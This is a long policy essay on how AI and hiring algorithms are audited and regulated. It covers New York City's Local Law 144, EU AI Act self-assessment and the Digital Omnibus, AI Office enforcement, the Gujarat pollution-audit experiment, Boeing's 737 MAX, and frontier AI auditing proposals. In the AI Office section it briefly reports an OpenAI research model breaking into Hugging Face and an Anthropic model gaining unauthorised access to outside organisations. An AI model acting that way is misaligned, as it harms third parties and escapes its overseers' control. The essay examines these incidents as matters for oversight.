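New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives to its software's output, which outsiders rarely know. California's SB 53, by contrast, applies to developers above fixed levels of computing power and revenue, so a company can seldom dispute whether that law covers it.

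### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that reads CVs and scores each applicant. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.

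The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool all year could owe more than $500,000. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Most employers rent their tools from a software vendor, but the law places all its duties on the employer because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

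### One tool, inside and outside the law

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In 2023 the department adopted a rule that limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The table shows how the rule would apply to a hypothetical employer whose software scores applicants from 0 to 100.

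| How the employer uses the software | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| It rejects everyone who scores below 60 and considers nothing else | Yes, because the score decides alone |
| The score counts for 40%, a recruiter's rating for 30% and experience for 30% | Yes, because the score has the greatest weight |
| The score counts for 33%, the recruiter's rating for 34% and experience for 33% | No, because the recruiter's rating has more weight |
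| The score and the recruiter's rating count for half each | No, because neither has more weight than the other |
| A recruiter picks a shortlist, and the employer removes anyone who scores below 60 | Yes, because the score overrules the recruiter |
| It searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply | No, because they have not yet applied for a job |

An employer can therefore leave the law's scope by moving a few percentage points of weight from one criterion to another, with almost no effect on who gets the job. Many employers never set such percentages. A recruiter who sees a score beside each CV may follow it nearly every time and still believe that it is only one factor among several. The employer decides whether the score matters enough for the law to apply, much as providers of AI systems can in some cases classify their own systems under the EU's AI Act. The employer need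 not tell the city what it decided, whereas a US federal official who thinks a listed system is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) objected that the department's first draft was already narrower than the law. The law lists spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets among the software it does not cover, which suggests that the council intended a wider scope. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examined 46 public comments on a later draft. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The department kept the test, as industry commenters wanted.

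### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to a retailer, and its tool selects 240 of the men and 136 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.34 ÷ 0.40, or 0.85. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The retailer is above that threshold, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

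Another 100 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected ten of them. The auditor has to report their number but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 100 were women, the tool selected 146 of 500 women, or 29.2%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. If all were men, it rises to 0.95. The actual ratio could therefore be above or below the four-fifths line, even though the published ratio is 0.85.

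Such gaps are common. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Where audits reported how many people had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those people belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, but when the researchers assumed instead that those people resembled the others, the figure was 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

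Another weakness is that, for tools that give scores, the calculation compares the shares of each group that score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, it interviews 8% of the men and 2% of the women. The ratio for interviews is then 0.25, and the law does not require the auditor to calculate it.

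The audited data may also come mostly from other companies, because employers that use the same tool can pool their records. An employer that has used the tool before must contribute its own data, but a reader often cannot tell how much of the total it supplied. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the department set no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit based on scores from a random number generator, which would be about equal for men and women however the real tool treated them. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

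Local Law 144 sets no passing score. If the retailer's ratio were 0.4, it could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law. City, state and federal laws against discrimination would still apply, though, and publishing a low ratio gives plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit under those laws. An employer may well decide that the city's fine for not publishing is the smaller risk.

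### Why silence proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. The research team had compiled a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and companies already known to have published audits. It then removed businesses far from New York and drew a random sample of 391 (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

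They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email. The researchers found two audits only after writing to the companies. The sample also overrepresents professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about how warehouses or restaurants hire.

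The study does not show how many of the employers with no audit on their websites, about 95% of the total, broke the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that the law does not cover. It may also have misjudged the law's scope, never heard of the law, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that have published something but cannot tell how many should have. Of 26 companies that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some or all of them may be right, but nobody outside the companies can check.

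The law did affect some decisions. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool, so the number of audits is not a reliable count of the tools the law covers.

Employers may also be publishing only their better results. Of the 386 impact ratios the Cornell team collected, nine were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In a later, larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, which suggests that employers withhold fewer poor results than the Cornell data alone would indicate. However, an audit contains many ratios,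 and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

### Auditors who need their clients

The department does not approve auditors. An auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and controls the data.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and found that auditors constantly struggled to get data. The law puts no duty on vendors, which worried about trade secrets and personal information, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers sometimes kept auditors out. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. The same auditor said the city's guidance hardly mentions how to choose the data, so a dishonest auditor could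 easily pick records that gave "stellar results".

Some clients had no record of applicants' sex or race. City guidance forbids auditors to guess these, but interviewees reported that some inferred them from names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is.

The interviewees disagreed about how close an auditor should be to a client. Many had audited companies they already worked with, and some also sold advice on data management or on preparing for an audit. Two found this advice more lucrative than the audits. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, to protect the auditors' independence. But an auditor who keeps more distance may get worse data, and one interviewee said that working closely with clients made the audits better. Some employers had another of their own departments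 do early audits and regarded that as independent.

Employers also have reasonable complaints. They have to pay for an audit every year, get data from a vendor that has no obligation to provide it, and wait until the notice period ends before using the tool. According to one auditor, the department changed the formula for scoring tools partway through, from the average score to the median, which caused delays and extra work. The law doesn't make clear whether penalties apply per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. Publishing an audit doesn't protect an employer from a discrimination claim based on it. Employers can also fairly complain that the law's scope is vague, although industry asked the city to keep the vaguest phrase.

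### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells the bias audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

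The state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline and pretended to have complaints about hiring tools. Most of the calls never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had received very few real complaints and had not looked into why. One likely reason is that applicants who get no notice don't know that a tool has scored them, so employers that ignore the law entirely are the least likely to attract complaints.

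The department had also examined 32 companies and, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. The department knew about all 32 companies because they had published audits. Even the stricter review therefore covered only employers that had accepted, at least in practice, that the law applied to them, and it could not show how many others had wrongly exempted themselves.

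The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak because a law that lets employers stay silent will produce little evidence of non-compliance. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use the city's technology office to examine them more closely. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It promised to review at most some of the possible violations the state had found.

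DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 that enforcement might become stricter. Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, by contrast requires employers to give notice when they use AI and also prohibits discriminatory uses of it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Because of that prohibition, an employer in Illinois cannot meet its duties just by publishing a bad result.

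Even with better complaint handling, employers would still decide whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues propose covering every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This rule would be much easier to check, but it would also remove a reason for employers to rely less on such tools. A smaller change would require each large employer to file a yearly statement of which scoring tools it uses in hiring, how much weight it gives them, and why it thinks any are exempt. The department could then compare a sample of those statements with the employers' hiring records, and penalise false statements if the law made them an offence.

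## The EU AI Act: providers certify their own high-risk systems

New York's law requires employers to hire an independent auditor for software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that makes this software checks its own system, as do the makers of most other systems the Act classes as high-risk. The EU check covers much more than bias, and the maximum fines are far higher than New York's. Companies don't have to do the check yet because in July 2026 the EU postponed these rules to 2 December 2027.

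The Act calls an organisation a provider if it develops an AI system and markets or uses it under its own name, and a deployer if it uses a system in its work. The terms correspond roughly to developer and adopter.

### How a provider checks its own system

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, border control and essential services such as credit. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure from EU product-safety law that checks whether a product meets the legal requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment alone in seven of the eight areas.

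Suppose a company has built software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. It first compiles a technical file describing the software's purpose, training data, tests, known weaknesses and human oversight. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for handling data, testing changes, reporting incidents and assigning responsibility. It then carries out the three checks in *Annex VI*. It verifies that its quality system complies with the Act, examines whether the file shows that the software meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and post-sale monitoring plans match the file.

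If the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration that the software complies and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. It keeps the file and the declaration for ten years in case an authority asks for them. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not when software that keeps learning changes in ways the company described in advance.

The company also registers the software in a mostly public EU database. Under *Annex VIII*, in the European Commission's edition, the entry includes the declaration, the instructions for use and a short description of the data and the software's logic. It does not include the technical file or the test results. An applicant can learn that the company has declared its software compliant, but not whether the evidence supports this.

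Many of the requirements depend on the provider's judgement. Suppose the company's tests show that the software shortlists 30% of qualified applicants with an unbroken work history, but only 24% of equally qualified applicants who took time off to raise children. The Act requires the company to look for such biases and take appropriate measures, but sets no maximum gap. It also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and the company makes that judgement first. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, should make such terms more precise. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

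Some deployers also have to do their own assessments. A bank that scores people's creditworthiness, for example, will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it starts scoring and notify the national authority of the result. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The few systems that need an outside assessor

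The eighth area is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. A provider may assess such a system alone only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, or specifications the Commission has issued in their place. Otherwise the provider must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Under *Annex VII* (European Commission edition), the notified body examines the technical file and the quality system, and continues to monitor the quality system. It can also demand the training data and run its own tests.

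The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, much as New York employers do with their auditors. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. The 2026 amendments added a second exception for systems under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on the most general models. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body and the provider pays.

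AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the existing procedures for those products, many of which require a notified body. Annex III also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. A company selling a triage model like the hospital's would therefore follow the medical-device procedure if the model counted as a medical device. Otherwise, the company would assess the model itself, without a notified body.

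Notified bodies can miss serious fraud. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. It visited PIP eight times over roughly a decade, always with advance notice, and never tested the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. An assessor that read only an AI provider's paperwork could make the same mistake, so the power to test the system matters more than visits to the provider.

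### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider can avoid the whole procedure if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk of harm, even though the system's use is on the list. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition, gives four grounds for this conclusion, which the table illustrates with invented recruitment tools.

| Ground | Tool that might qualify |
|---|---|
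| It performs a narrow procedural task | It converts CVs into a common format |
| It improves the result of work a person has already done | It corrects the grammar of a recruiter's report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace human judgement | It alerts a manager that a recruiter has begun rejecting far more applicants |
| It prepares for an assessment | It translates applications before a recruiter reads them |

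The fourth ground resembles the "preparatory" category in the rules for Brazil's courts, but the Act limits it by always treating a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. The Act is therefore a clear improvement on New York's rule, because the warehouse company can't exempt software that ranks applicants, even if employers say they give the ranking little weight.

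A tool that only extracts each applicant's years of experience from a CV is harder to classify. The provider could call it preparatory, even if recruiters read only applications from the people with the most experience. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category through disclaimers or a narrow description of the system under the Commission's draft guidelines.

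A provider that decides its system is not high-risk must document its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system, and show the reasoning to a national authority on request. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, can evaluate the system, overrule the provider and set a deadline for compliance. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider that corrects an honest mistake in time avoids the fine, but an authority will often struggle to tell whether a mistake was honest.

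### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The table compares some of its changes with the Commission's proposal. Much of the table draws on a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

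| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards and other tools are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
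| Registration of self-exempted systems | Required, with a summary of the grounds | Abolished | Required, without the summary |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies take supporting measures, but need not guarantee any level |

Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that many had considered the original timetable unrealistic. There is a good case for waiting, because without standards each provider would have to interpret the Act's general terms for itself and then certify that it had met its own interpretation.

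In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about postponing the central safeguards while AI was changing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible. People screened by software for jobs or loans must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, though data protection and discrimination law already apply. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the Commission's flexible start in favour of fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, most providers will have to assess themselves without them.

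The Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began, unless their design changed significantly, and the Omnibus moves this cut-off along with the start date. If the warehouse company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design indefinitely without a conformity assessment, unless it sells to public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption saves companies from redesigning products that were legal when they launched, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards.

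The data protection bodies warned that abolishing the registration duty would encourage providers to claim the exemption improperly. The lawmakers kept the duty, which they called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the entry to reduce costs. A provider must still name the ground it relies on, but no longer has to submit the "short summary of the grounds" required by the earlier text (in Statewatch's *Annex II*) or list the countries where it sells the system.

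The saving is small, because the provider must still write the full reasoning for its own files. The loss to the public and to regulators is larger. A journalist or trade union can see that a company considers its recruitment tool "preparatory", but not why, and has no right under the Act to request the reasoning. A Portuguese authority that wants to check self-exempted systems on sale in Portugal can no longer find them by searching the entries by country.

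### Are checks after the sale enough?

Cost is one reason for letting providers assess themselves. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of its value. If that estimate is close, cost alone is a weak reason to let a company that sells many copies assess itself, though it matters more for a small company.

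The shortage of outside assessors is a better reason for letting providers certify their own systems. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines under its new medical-device rules, partly because notified bodies, the organizations that assess products for certification, could not certify all the devices in time. Requiring notified bodies to examine every hiring, credit and education system as well could have kept useful products off the market. The Act's recitals describe the limited role of outside assessors as suitable for an initial phase, because certifiers have little experience with this kind of AI.

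Providers also know their systems best, but as with AI companies' safety tests, that is a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

The system therefore depends on authorities finding bad assessments after the sale. They can demand documents, test systems, order corrections and take products off the market. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to somewhat larger firms. If the warehouse company has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000. With a 2% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €6,000, about what the Commission thought verification would cost. The company also risks losing customers, but an employer cannot easily tell whether a self-assessment was done carefully.

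The chance of detection may be low at first. Every member state should have named a single point of contact for market surveillance by August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This count is a rough measure, since a country can have a competent authority and still notify the Commission late, or notify it of a contact who has no staff. The postponement gives governments until December 2027 to prepare.

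The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament, although Parliament or the Council can block the change. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Most of the evidence on self-assessment will come from national authorities. If they inspect few systems, they will find few false declarations, and self-assessment will seem to work well.

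### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025. All providers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

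The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. By August 2025 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

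Signatories write a safety framework, set their own limits for acceptable risk, and send the AI Office the framework and a report on each model. They can release a model without the Office approving either document. This arrangement gives a regulator more information than California's law does, but it lacks the approval stage Braithwaite proposed.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, normally chosen by the company, to test models with systemic risk. A company may do without them if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while few people can do this work, but a company could cause the shortage itself by offering poor access or a short deadline.

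Companies that do not sign a code must show in another way that they comply. Signing does not prove compliance, and the Omnibus states that such codes create no legal presumption of it. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

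The Omnibus also put the Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on one of its models, the Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a start-up that built a similar tool on the same model. The Office can appoint outside auditors for the systems it supervises. It can also inspect business premises, but only in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their work elsewhere. If a company under investigation offers to change its conduct, the Office can make the offer binding and fine the company for breaking it, a power the White House lacked over the promises it collected in 2023.

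The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked additional questions of providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

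In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. Uuk writes that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

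Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking. The Commission could reply that other models in the test were already on sale, or that a provider's duty to manage a released model's risks includes learning from such failures. If the exclusion covers the break-in, the EU has much the same gap as California. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高.

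By early December the Office had announced no fines or orders to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it is sensible to ask for evidence before acting, but the companies under scrutiny supply that evidence. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results.

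## Outside checks on AI developers: proposals and evidence on auditors

The EU's AI Office relies largely on what companies tell it. An outside auditor could look for evidence that a company would rather not send, but most auditors are paid by the companies they check. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

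### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. A certified auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution board. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

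Researchers studied all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid about $480 on average | A central fund paid a flat fee of about $900 |
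| Second measurement | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From 2010 the fee ranged from $700 to $1,050, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

The usual price of an audit was well below the cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably never took all the samples. To check the auditors' readings, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at some ordinary plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention.

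Across all pollutants, about 29 in every 100 readings under the ordinary system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, compared with about five in every 100 under the reformed system, a fall of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

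The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the way the board punished violations, since it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More truthful reports led plants to pollute less only where a bad report was likely to bring a heavy penalty.

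The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Auditors' readings rose sharply when the reward for accuracy began, which suggests that the reward had an effect of its own. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not change that. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have begun to collude with the colleges. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

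### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of an aircraft on the agency's behalf. The FAA has delegated work in this way for decades because it lacks the staff to examine every component, and flying became much safer over the same period. Under the system in force when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company selected, paid and managed these employees, although they were supposed to represent the FAA.

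Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong readings.

The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had faced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

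The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well. Boeing had presented it as a small change to an existing system and later made it more powerful. The FAA had also delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing. A regulator can reasonably delegate routine work if it keeps the dangerous parts, but the FAA no longer knew enough to tell which parts were dangerous. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and forbade managers to interfere with them.

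### Five conditions for a useful check

These cases suggest five questions about any outside check: who appoints the checker, who pays, what the checker can see, who receives the findings, and what happens if they are bad.

Who appoints and pays auditors matters because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, removing that reason required changing both appointment and payment. If the board had assigned the auditors but let the plants set the fee, a plant could still have rewarded a favorable report. A higher fee alone might have achieved little, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and do the same work, but the second measurements made dishonesty risky.

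Even an honest auditor can find only what their access allows. An independently appointed auditor who saw only the triage hospital's daytime records would still pass the model. The FAA could in principle have demanded everything Boeing knew about MCAS, but it did not know what to ask for.

Audit findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. At Boeing, they stayed with employees who had good reason to keep quiet. In Gujarat, they reached the board but changed conduct only at the plants the board was likely to punish severely. Leaving publication to the client is also risky, because some New York employers paid for audits of their hiring software and then did not post them.

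By these standards, the auditors that American AI companies have promised to hire start in a weak position, because their clients choose and pay them. The companies could improve this modestly by putting the fees into a common fund, letting a public body match auditors to companies, and having a second auditor repeat a random fifth of the work. This would require only an agreement among the companies, not a new regulator.

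### Four proposals for AI

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of AI developers. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported its launch in January. The same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors verify companies' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

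The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. Brundage argued for this again in a podcast with Alan Rozenshtein of the website Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*). The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument. An audit of released products would have missed the research model that did most of the damage, but an auditor of the company could have asked which tests ran without monitoring.

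Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence each audit deserves, on a four-level scale. At the first level, the best that current practice achieves, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and covers risks across the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They concede that nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

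Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, makes a narrower proposal in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He argues that officials do not know enough to write good safety standards, so for now laboratories should keep writing their own plans, but private organisations should verify that they follow them. California's SB 53 does not provide for such verification. An insurer could require it before covering a laboratory's legal liability. Federal agencies would oversee the verifiers, who would report both publicly and privately.

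Ball compares SB 53 to a law that made a supermarket chain publish its accounts but let nobody audit them. He says people are then left to argue online about whether a company has kept its own rules, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex. A verifier with access could have established some of the facts, such as which safeguards OpenAI had in place when its staff used the model. But it would also have had to interpret the ambiguous rule, and a verifier that depends on the laboratory for its next contract is not the best judge of that. Verifying that a company follows its plan also does not make a weak plan stronger.

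The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield goes further and would let private organisations do much of the regulating. In a 2019 paper, she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, described a regulatory market in which the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer has to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

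Suppose the government wants no model on sale to help users attack power stations. One private regulator might require long tests before release, and another constant monitoring afterwards. Developers would tend to choose the cheaper one. The government would then try to misuse models under each regulator, and if those under the cheaper one failed more often, that regulator would lose its licence. Without this test and penalty, developers would look for the most lenient regulator. For rare but catastrophic dangers, there may be no failures to count before a catastrophe occurs.

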